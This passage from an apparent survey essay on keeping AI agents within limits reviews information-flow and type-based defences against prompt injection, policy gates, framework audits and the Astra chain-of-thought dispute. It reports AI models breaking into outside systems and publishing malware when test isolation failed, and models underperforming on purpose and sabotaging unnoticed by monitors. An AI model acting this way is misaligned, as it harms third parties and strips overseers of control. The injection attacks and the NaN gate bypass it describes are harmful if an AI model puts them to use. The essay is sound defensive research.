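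Two of the researchers' choices limit what the zeros show. First, they labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo injection targets it. This makes the test clean, but an owner labelling her own mailbox has no list of attacks to work from, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attacker past the checks. Second, the policies concern the decision to call a tool more than the text passed to it, so an attacker could spoil a summary that the agent sends to a colleague without breaking any rule. AgentDojo counts some such cases as successful attacks, but the researchers removed them from the totals.

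Some of the lost tasks are ones that the policies are supposed to block, such as several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Others were lost because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or opened data it did not need.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison between confined and unprotected agents is uneven. Studies count a confined agent's task as failed if the policy blocks a necessary action, even if the user could have approved it, but they let all of an unprotected agent's actions through as though somebody had approved each one. In practice, many assistants ask their users before doing anything consequential, and a policy that can clear some actions as safe reduces how often they need to ask.

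The researchers therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes, and what share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent has five tasks. It completes two without approval, one with a single approval and one with three, and fails the last. The share is then 40% for k = 0, 60% for k = 1 and 80% for k = 3.

Prudentia is a planner built on top of FIDES. It tells the model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can look for a plan that needs no approval. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to state why it must and which tools it will call next. It can also ask the owner to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the owner can vouch for the list once instead of approving ten actions.

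The following results are for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Over the whole benchmark, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals, the agent with labels needed about 32, and FIDES needed about 19. All three completed similar numbers of tasks. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals, and FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

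No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that the owner would give it. An owner who vouches for data gets fewer questions but has a harder task, because she has to notice a planted item among the ten before the agent acts on any of them.

### A wrapper around secrets

CaMeL and FIDES follow data while a program runs. TACIT, the system of Odersky and colleagues in which agents write Scala scripts, prevents leaks by checking each script before it runs. Its main device is a wrapper called `Classified`. In simplified form, a script that handles the owner's tax return could contain these lines:

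```
val taxes = readClassified("taxes/return.txt")
val size = taxes.map(text => text.length)
val leak = taxes.map(text => { mail.send(text); text })
```

The first line reads the file, but the script receives the text inside a wrapper and has no permission to take it out. The `map` operation applies a function to the wrapped text and puts the result in a new wrapper. It accepts only functions with an empty capture set, which cannot pass the text on. Counting characters needs no capability, so the compiler accepts the second line. The function on the third line uses `mail`, so the compiler rejects the whole script.

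If the script prints `size`, the owner sees the number on her screen, but the model that wrote the script receives only `Classified(****)`. For work that needs a language model, such as a summary, the script can pass the wrapped text to a second model on a machine the owner trusts, which returns a wrapped answer. The first model never reads the tax return, so nothing it writes later can reveal the return's contents. But it also can't base its next step on those contents, so a request such as "if I owe more than $1,000, email my accountant" would need a deliberate exception.

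The researchers tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten injections. In 11 further trials, the user's own prompt asked for the secrets, either openly or by claiming some authority. They ran every trial once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, plain text |
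|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |

The totals for plain text make the models look safer than they were. MiniMax leaked in three of its 120 trials with injections, but in eight of the 11 trials where the user asked for secrets. Both of Sonnet's leaks also occurred in trials where the user asked for secrets.

The wrapper did not reduce how much ordinary work the agents did. In the trials with injections, Sonnet completed 99.2% of tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gain is partly an artefact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

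They also measured how writing Scala affects an agent's performance. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written company policy. Three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls, which the researchers credit to the clearer structure of the results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems. The agents had much the same tools either way, so these figures measure the effect of the language, not of withholding information.

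On AgentDojo, with the same two models as CaMeL, only one injection counted as successful. It was a recommendation for a different hotel, planted among the reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark's scoring code checked only for the other hotel's name. The published comparison does not include an unprotected agent, so we can't tell how many of the other injections the compiler stopped and how many the models would have ignored anyway.

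### A type for everything the agent may do

The wrapper protects certain data, whereas *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types to limit everything an agent does. Its system, ELBA, is written in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows whether it can do anything besides calculate. A program of type `Int` can only calculate a whole number. If any part of the program deletes a file, the compiler gives it the type `IO Int` and rejects it wherever the surrounding code needs an `Int`.

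`IO` allows every kind of outside action, so it is too broad to serve as a policy. The programmer can define a narrower effect type that allows only a few chosen operations. One example is an agent that compiles reference lists and may only write entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
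appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first function takes search terms and returns identifiers of papers, the second fetches the entry for one paper, and the third writes an entry to the file. The agent must produce a program of type `BibIO ()`. The program may sort, filter and combine entries in any way, but it cannot call Haskell's general function for writing files, because that function has an `IO` type. Only `dblpFetchBib` can create a `Trusted Bib`, so the agent cannot write an entry it has made up. On 100 research topics, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references, while ELBA made no such mistakes in 925.

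Running the agent takes three steps:

1. The developer's program asks the model for a piece of code and states what type it must have.
2. The compiler checks the code. If the type is wrong, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The code runs. If the agent needs to react to something it has read, the code can call another agent and pass on the text.

The second agent's code must fit the type required at that point in the first agent's program. The first agent can therefore give the second fewer rights than its own, but never more. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the types guarantee for all ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from the model, checks the code's type and runs it. The proof allows the model to return any code, so the result holds for any weights.

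For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they combined these types with labels from the LIO library. A subagent that reads text from an untrusted source keeps only the rights that source would have. The benchmark's standard attacks could not test this restriction, because all four models resisted all 105 injections even without policies. The researchers instead simulated subagents that were already following an injected instruction. Whenever a subagent was about to receive a planted instruction, they replaced its entire prompt with the text containing that instruction, so it had no other instructions. They ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model.

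| Model | Injections resisted, no policies | Injections resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 | 523 of 735 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, but Opus 4.7 completed a third fewer tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 44% fewer. The attacks did not cause this drop, since even with no attack Opus 4.7 completed only ten of the 21 tasks with policies, compared with 18 without them. CaMeL did worse in the same test, completing five tasks with its policies and 15 without them. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it reads something new.

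The simulation gives an attacker complete control over what a subagent tries to do, so it is a harder test than the standard attacks. But the attackers' goals came from the benchmark and were not designed to get around these policies. An attacker who knew the policies would look for ways to do harm using the actions they permit.

### Gates made from a written policy

Someone has to write the policies for all these systems. Many companies already have rules for their staff in ordinary prose, and NOMOS turns such a document into a gate:

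1. Software divides the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and only rules that appear in a majority of the attempts survive.
3. Software checks that each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The remaining rules form a gate that checks every tool call without using a language model.

The gate relies only on facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming the customer has agreed.

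The third step catches mistakes that would make a gate useless. One shop's policy required staff to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two lookups that identify customers, so no conversation could have begun. For τ²-bench's airline, the model proposed 79 rules, of which ten remained at the end. In a separate trial with the checks switched off, the airline's gate had 14 rules, eight of which could never work.

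Yu and colleagues ran 250 simulated airline conversations under each condition. The third and fourth columns below count changes to the airline's database, such as cancelling a booking.

| Agent model | Gate | Changes made | Changes against the policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | No | 353 | 234 | 39.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Yes | 116 | 3 | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 413 | 359 | 22.8% |
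| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 28 | 2 | 46.8% |

The gate refused 226 attempted changes by the Gemma agent, and both agents completed more tasks than before. The Llama agent succeeded in 117 conversations but made only 28 changes, so it left the database unchanged in at least 89 of its successes. Many of the tasks test whether the agent refuses a customer's request that breaks the rules, and an agent can pass such a test if its gate blocks nearly everything. The results show that the gate prevents forbidden changes, but they are weak evidence that the Llama agent could still make permitted ones.

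The shop provides better evidence on that point. The Gemma agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it (582 versus 611), but the number that broke the policy fell from 188 to 40. It completed 50.2% of tasks with the gate and 52.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A few hand-written rules can achieve a similar gain. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four gates for the same airline, which raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which checks whether the rules allow a cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct. Only 5% of another gate's refusals were correct. The gates added little in the shop, because the shop's own tools already reject many forbidden changes.

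### Why the costs differ

The table compares tasks completed in runs without attacks. The CaMeL result for Slack is the one from Zhou and colleagues' test.

| System and test | Model | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | Headline configuration | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 24% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo Slack | GPT-4o | 93% | 48% |
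| ELBA, AgentDojo Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 48% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 71% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39% | 48% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 57% |

The most important difference is whether an agent has to act on something it finds while reading. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depends on the data in 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but in only 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its workspace tasks. In the WASP benchmark, an agent has to comment on a post or vote for it on a simulated website, and it never needs the text of the post to know which button to press. Kolluri and colleagues found that Prudentia stopped every attack on WASP without asking for any approval and, with all four models they tested, completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

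In the hardest tasks, the user's request and the attack both have the agent read a name or an address in a message and then send something to it. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they repaired a rule in their gate for Slack. The rule had never taken effect because it checked a field that the tool did not have, and attackers succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. After the repair, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Across AgentDojo's four settings, their gates reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by between 5 and 76 percentage points, almost entirely because of tasks in which the agent finds the target by reading.

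The scoring rules also affect whether a gate raises or lowers the score. The airline test counts a forbidden change as a failure, so a gate that prevents one can raise the score, but AgentDojo's ordinary tasks give no credit for obeying the policy, so blocking a necessary action can only lower the score.

Better models lose less performance when data is hidden behind variable names. Without any policies, hiding the data lowered FIDES's score by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often misused the names, and by 6.3 points with o1. But a stronger model still can't complete a task that requires a forbidden action. The four models in the ELBA test are far more capable than GPT-4o, and they still completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks when restricted.

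### What a perfect score adds

Zero leaks in 131 trials would be modest evidence on its own. Even if the trials were independent, the true leak rate could still be about 2%. The much stronger claim that no accepted script can leak through any channel in the model depends on the proofs about the type system and on a compiler and library that match them.

Tests can show that an implementation departs from its design, as they did with the ineffective Slack rule, but they miss any fault that the chosen attacks don't trigger. CaMeL resisted nearly every AgentDojo injection even though its interpreter could leak information through skipped branches, as Garby and colleagues described.

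A policy can also be wrong even when the software enforces it perfectly. In tests of NOMOS on banking tasks, the gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account. But in eight of 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent responded to the injection by paying someone the account holder had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permits payments to known recipients.

The airline's gate had the opposite fault, because its compiled rule blocked upgrades that the company's policy allows. The policy forbids anyone to modify a basic economy flight, but also lets passengers on such flights upgrade to another cabin. To find out whether the gate's refusals were justified, Yu and colleagues first compared them with hand-written rules. The two matched on all 228 refusals, but the hand-written rules contained the same mistake. The researchers found it only when they had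 another model compare a sample of the refusals with the full policy, and then checked the disputed cases themselves.

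## What deployed systems show

A proof about a gate assumes that every action passes through it, that it is configured correctly and that the trusted base works. Researchers can check these assumptions in a benchmark because they set up the gate themselves, but in ordinary use, whether the assumptions hold depends on developers, suppliers and a company's plans for its next model.

### What agent frameworks check by default

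Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that includes the code for passing a model's tool calls to the tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of the public source code of three such products, each at a fixed version: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The audit looked for any deterministic check that runs after the model has written a tool call and blocks the call if its particular values are not allowed.

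None of the three had such a check by default.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and its inputs usually have the right form | Whether the values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the account key permits it | Whether the amount, customer and other payment details are allowed |

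All three therefore let the model make any well-formed call to a tool it has been shown, unless the developer adds a check. Anyone who can influence what the model writes can then misuse the agent's permissions, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed model output containing a request to redirect a shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code made the change in a simulated shop, while a gate called ScopeGate, which checks the account against a list of verified ones, blocked the same request.

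The audit covers default settings, and Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live services. LangChain offers a human approval step that developers can switch on, and Stripe's own servers may check more than its public code does. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that pass tasks to one another, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph. This makes it less likely that Mellafe Zuvic misread the code, but neither study measures how many companies add the missing check.

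The framework's missing check matters more with some models than with others. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. One person wrote all the scenarios, and each lasted a single turn, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. But a company that handles many requests has a reason to choose a cheaper model, and may then need the missing check more.

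Adding a gate also adds code that can be wrong, even when the rule is as simple as a spending cap. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment only if it was greater than the limit. Any greater-than comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so a payment of NaN dollars passed. Mellafe Zuvic caught the mistake in testing, and the gate now requires a finite number between zero and the limit. It has since refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned the reason for each refusal, though these are small numbers.

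### Limits that have shipped

Amazon's gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools, provides the kind of check that the audit found missing. Brooker gives an example rule that permits a refund if the request comes from the user "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500.

To explain the benefits of such a gateway, Brooker uses a stricter rule that caps each refund at the purchase price and allows only one per order. Even if the gateway enforced the printed rule perfectly, an agent could issue 100 refunds of $499 for a single $20 order, a total of $49,900, unless the refund tool rejected them. To enforce the stricter rule, the gateway or the tool would need the price of each order and a record of earlier refunds.

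Amazon's software also translates policies that customers write in ordinary language. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this if a language model did the translating, on the grounds that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even output produced in advance. That seems too strict when the model reads only the company's own rules, since an attacker who sends an email today cannot influence a policy compiled last month. But a mistranslated rule stays in force until somebody notices it, as happened with the airline gate that blocked permitted upgrades.

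Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that a page from one site cannot read the email open on another. An agent that works across several sites could carry data between them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome browser limits this by giving the agent a list of permitted origins (roughly, individual websites) for each task. The agent may read from the origins on the list, but may click and type only on those marked as writable. If a user asks the agent to order a tap, the list might include a plumbing shop but not the user's bank. Chrome can also hide an advertisement from the agent if it comes from an unlisted origin, even when it appears on the shop's page.

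This is a coarse form of information-flow control, with websites in place of labels. The browser enforces the list, but a trained model helps decide what goes on it. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic judges whether the site is relevant. The critic is a second Gemini model that receives a description of the proposed action but no raw web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. The page can still influence the first model, whose proposals the critic judges, and the critic can make mistakes. A guarantee that the agent stays on relevant sites would have to include the critic's weights in the trusted base.

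Other parts of the design are deterministic. A web address that the model writes must be a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker. Sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, trigger a request for confirmation, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords. However, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages. The first release also had simpler origin limits, which tracked only the writable list.

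Parker describes the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model pattern, and Google Cloud also links Chrome's auto browse feature to CaMeL. Google took the separation of a trusted model from untrusted text from this research. Neither account mentions an interpreter that labels each value and checks the labels before every tool call. Amazon's example rule likewise checks the size of a refund and who requested it, but not where the amount came from. As the companies describe them, these production systems use parts of the information-flow designs but not the parts that the noninterference proofs depend on.

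### Isolation that was missing

Companies that test whether their models can break into computers rely on isolation to protect everyone else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a misconfiguration left tests built by an outside partner connected to the internet. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but this did not block the connection.

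- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026.
- Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place. They therefore do not refute any theorem that assumes isolation, but they are evidence against taking that assumption for granted. OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped in July by exploiting an unknown flaw in the isolation, which was a failure of the trusted base. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its tests, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment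 and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

The connection was open and the usual safeguards were switched off for testing, so little constrained the models except their own tendencies. Anthropic later rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have done so reliably, but a set that reviews the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that everything around it was simulated. A rule that blocks outside connections would have worked regardless of what the model wrote.

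The failure rate calculated from these incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or one in about 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which makes the rate one in about 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a great deal of work unrelated to hacking, not because any model had become safer. Neither total can be used to estimate how often a model attacks real systems when isolation is missing, because that requires the number of runs in which isolation was missing and a real target was within reach.

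The number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed its own case, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Its first search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Most incidents elsewhere are reported without any total, and a limit that holds rarely produces a report. A firewall that blocks a model's connection may leave only one line in a log that nobody reads. Public incidents can therefore show ways that isolation fails, but not how often properly configured isolation works.

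### The dispute over Astra

A limit on a network's depth needs no firewall to enforce it, but the company that designs the network can change the limit in its next model. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*), the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for the looped transformer.

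Looping appeals to companies because it gets more out of a model of a given size. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44, but stores the weights of only 22. Each token still takes about as much computation as it would with 44 separate layers. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A later comparison that Raschka describes kept the total number of weights and the computation per token about equal, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to what looping itself contributes, and savings of that size are still useful when customers complain about cost.

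The report alarmed safety researchers because developers read the chain of thought to find out what their models are doing. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to or quoted were less worried about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the method and take it further.

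OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn writes that Pachocki and colleagues said they had limited how far Astra uses looping, which would confirm that it does use looping, but Pachocki never mentions looping in his published statement. Raschka notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit the statement equally well.

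| Claim about Astra | Standing in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| It runs some layers more than once per token | Reported from an anonymous source, without official confirmation |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | Measured and published by OpenAI |
| Looping caused that change | Not established |

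Outsiders cannot check Pachocki's statement about depth because he gave a ratio without the two depths or how they were counted. By contrast, anyone can calculate a bound for Gemma 3 from its code. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that companies publish how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as one measure.

Greenblatt also raised the problem that the number of loops might be adjustable after training. An ordinary network's layers are fixed once training ends, but some looped networks can run for more loops than they usually did in training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written the day after the report, mentions a research model called Huginn that trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64. For such a network, a bound on depth holds only for a given loop setting, so it depends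 on configuration, as a firewall does. The usable range may be small. In another experiment described in the post, looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, and the largest published looped model uses only two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's loop count can be adjusted.

It is also unclear how much protection a factor of two leaves. The forum post reports an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing anything down. If that rate held throughout, twice as many layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold. But the estimate comes from comparing open models that differ in other ways too, and the post predicts that extra loops will help less than extra layers. Another rough estimate in the post is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at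 evading monitors on one benchmark. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts on circuit complexity about such limits. Their shared view so far is that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

OpenAI's measurements are more informative than the argument about architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*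 quotes the system card's finding that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

These results need not come from looping. Raschka observes that stronger models tend to write less because they make fewer mistakes, and that the small GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why monitoring works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of that text even when told to. Depth is relevant only to the first reason. The second is a tendency that appears to have weakened sharply. Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for a model's control over its own chain of thought rose from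 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the depth of OpenAI's models has at most doubled since 2023, and their reasoning has become harder to monitor anyway. Capping a model's depth does not make it write out the reasoning that a monitor needs to see. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

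The architecture does not keep OpenAI or its competitors near the present depth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. In Europe, a code of practice calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office. Such a report could alert regulators to a deeper model, but it would not set a maximum depth.

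## Arguments about generality and about harms outside the formal model

Companies will keep a restriction on their AI systems only as long as the restricted systems can do the work customers pay for. No theorem establishes whether restricted systems can do that work. Gumbau Mezquita's attempted proof that safety and generality conflict fails on a small example, but this doesn't show that a restricted system would be useful. The other arguments on both sides are about how AI is developed, sold and trained.

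### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts instead from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. The slides of a talk from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument in steps:

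1. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks.
2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it.
3. Automated research and development produces better technology, which speeds up further research.
4. This leads to AI services for every task, including the task of developing new services.

Drexler concludes that the ability to develop any service on demand is already general intelligence, so general intelligence doesn't require building a single general agent. If he is right, giving each service narrow permissions sacrifices little capability. For example, one service can read invoices without access to a bank account, while another makes payments without access to email.

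The argument allows for agents, so companies that sell them do not refute it. An EA Forum entry quotes Drexler as calling agents "a class of service-providing products", which developers may build but don't need for progress. The argument's weak point is combining services. Before paying a plumber, for example, someone has to consider together the invoice, the bank balance and whether the tap still drips. If the homeowner does this, she becomes the slowest part of the process. If a model does it, that model needs information from all the services and some control over them, which makes it an agent again.

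Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* finds that the abstract model fits "quite well", although language models turned out very different from anything the original report had anticipated. One difference is that developers now use the same model for many services. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools on this ground. A model used to read invoices may also be able to break into a server. Its permissions can still be narrow, but because its abilities are broad, the software around it has to set those limits.

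Mark Miller, whose thesis supplied the capability model described earlier, applies the same idea to relations between AI systems in *Gaming the Future*, a book with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson. They want people and AIs to cooperate through voluntary exchange, with capabilities protecting each party from the others. For example, if the owner's assistant is buying a tap from a seller's agent, the assistant can create an electronic purse, put $200 in it and send the agent a reference to it. The agent can take the $200 but can't reach the account, whatever its weights are. This protection only covers what the other party can take without consent, so a persuasive seller could still talk the assistant into paying $200 for a $40 tap.

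### A system that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions, but it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. People could use it for scientific research, as a check on actions that AI agents propose, and to help build more intelligent systems safely.

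Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. If it predicts that a bank will fail and customers read the prediction, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded in training for correct predictions could learn to favour predictions that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world. They would also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody read the answer.

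These precautions give different kinds of assurance. A system without tools cannot make payments, whatever its weights are. Whether it lacks goals depends on how training turned out, and the paper claims only to reduce the risk that agency emerges.

Other people can also supply the missing tools. A short program can query the system for the action that would best achieve some aim, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The combination is an agent, even though its central component only answers questions. Whether a Scientist AI stays harmless therefore depends partly on access control, specifically on who may connect software to it.

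### The economic argument against tools

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs. The essay uses Holden Karnofsky's definition of a tool, which he illustrated with Google Maps. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best by some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action.

Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a person's share of the time a task takes is h, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. The whole task then becomes

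1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. If an invoice takes ten minutes to handle and the owner spends five of them checking it, even an infinitely fast assistant can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, Gwern reports that by about 2007 games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

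The argument implies that users will stop approving every action, and evidence from agents in 2026 supports this prediction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers between two and 17 weeks. Much of that advantage would disappear if an engineer had to approve each command.

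But the argument concerns people, whereas a gate is automated and can compare a payment with a $500 limit in a tiny fraction of a second, so h stays close to zero. The drawback of gates is that they refuse some useful actions. In the experiments, these refusals blocked anywhere from none to most of the agent's tasks. So far, companies sell agents that work for long periods without approval, and Amazon also sells the gateway that limits them. This suggests that customers who want autonomy will also pay for some restrictions on it, but it is weak evidence that strict limits will survive, because commercial gateways omit much of what the stricter research designs enforce.

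### The learning argument

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an assistant has to learn the amount above which its owner wants to approve a payment, somewhere between $0 and $1,000. It would need on the order of 1,000 random past decisions to find this threshold to within about a dollar. If it can choose its questions, it can ask about $500, then $250 or $750, and halve the range each time. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

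Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. Networks can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute. Training software can choose the next examples and the size of each adjustment, and other programs can design the network. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a proof that agents can't be worse than tools, provided they have enough data to learn when acting helps. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it does what a tool would do.

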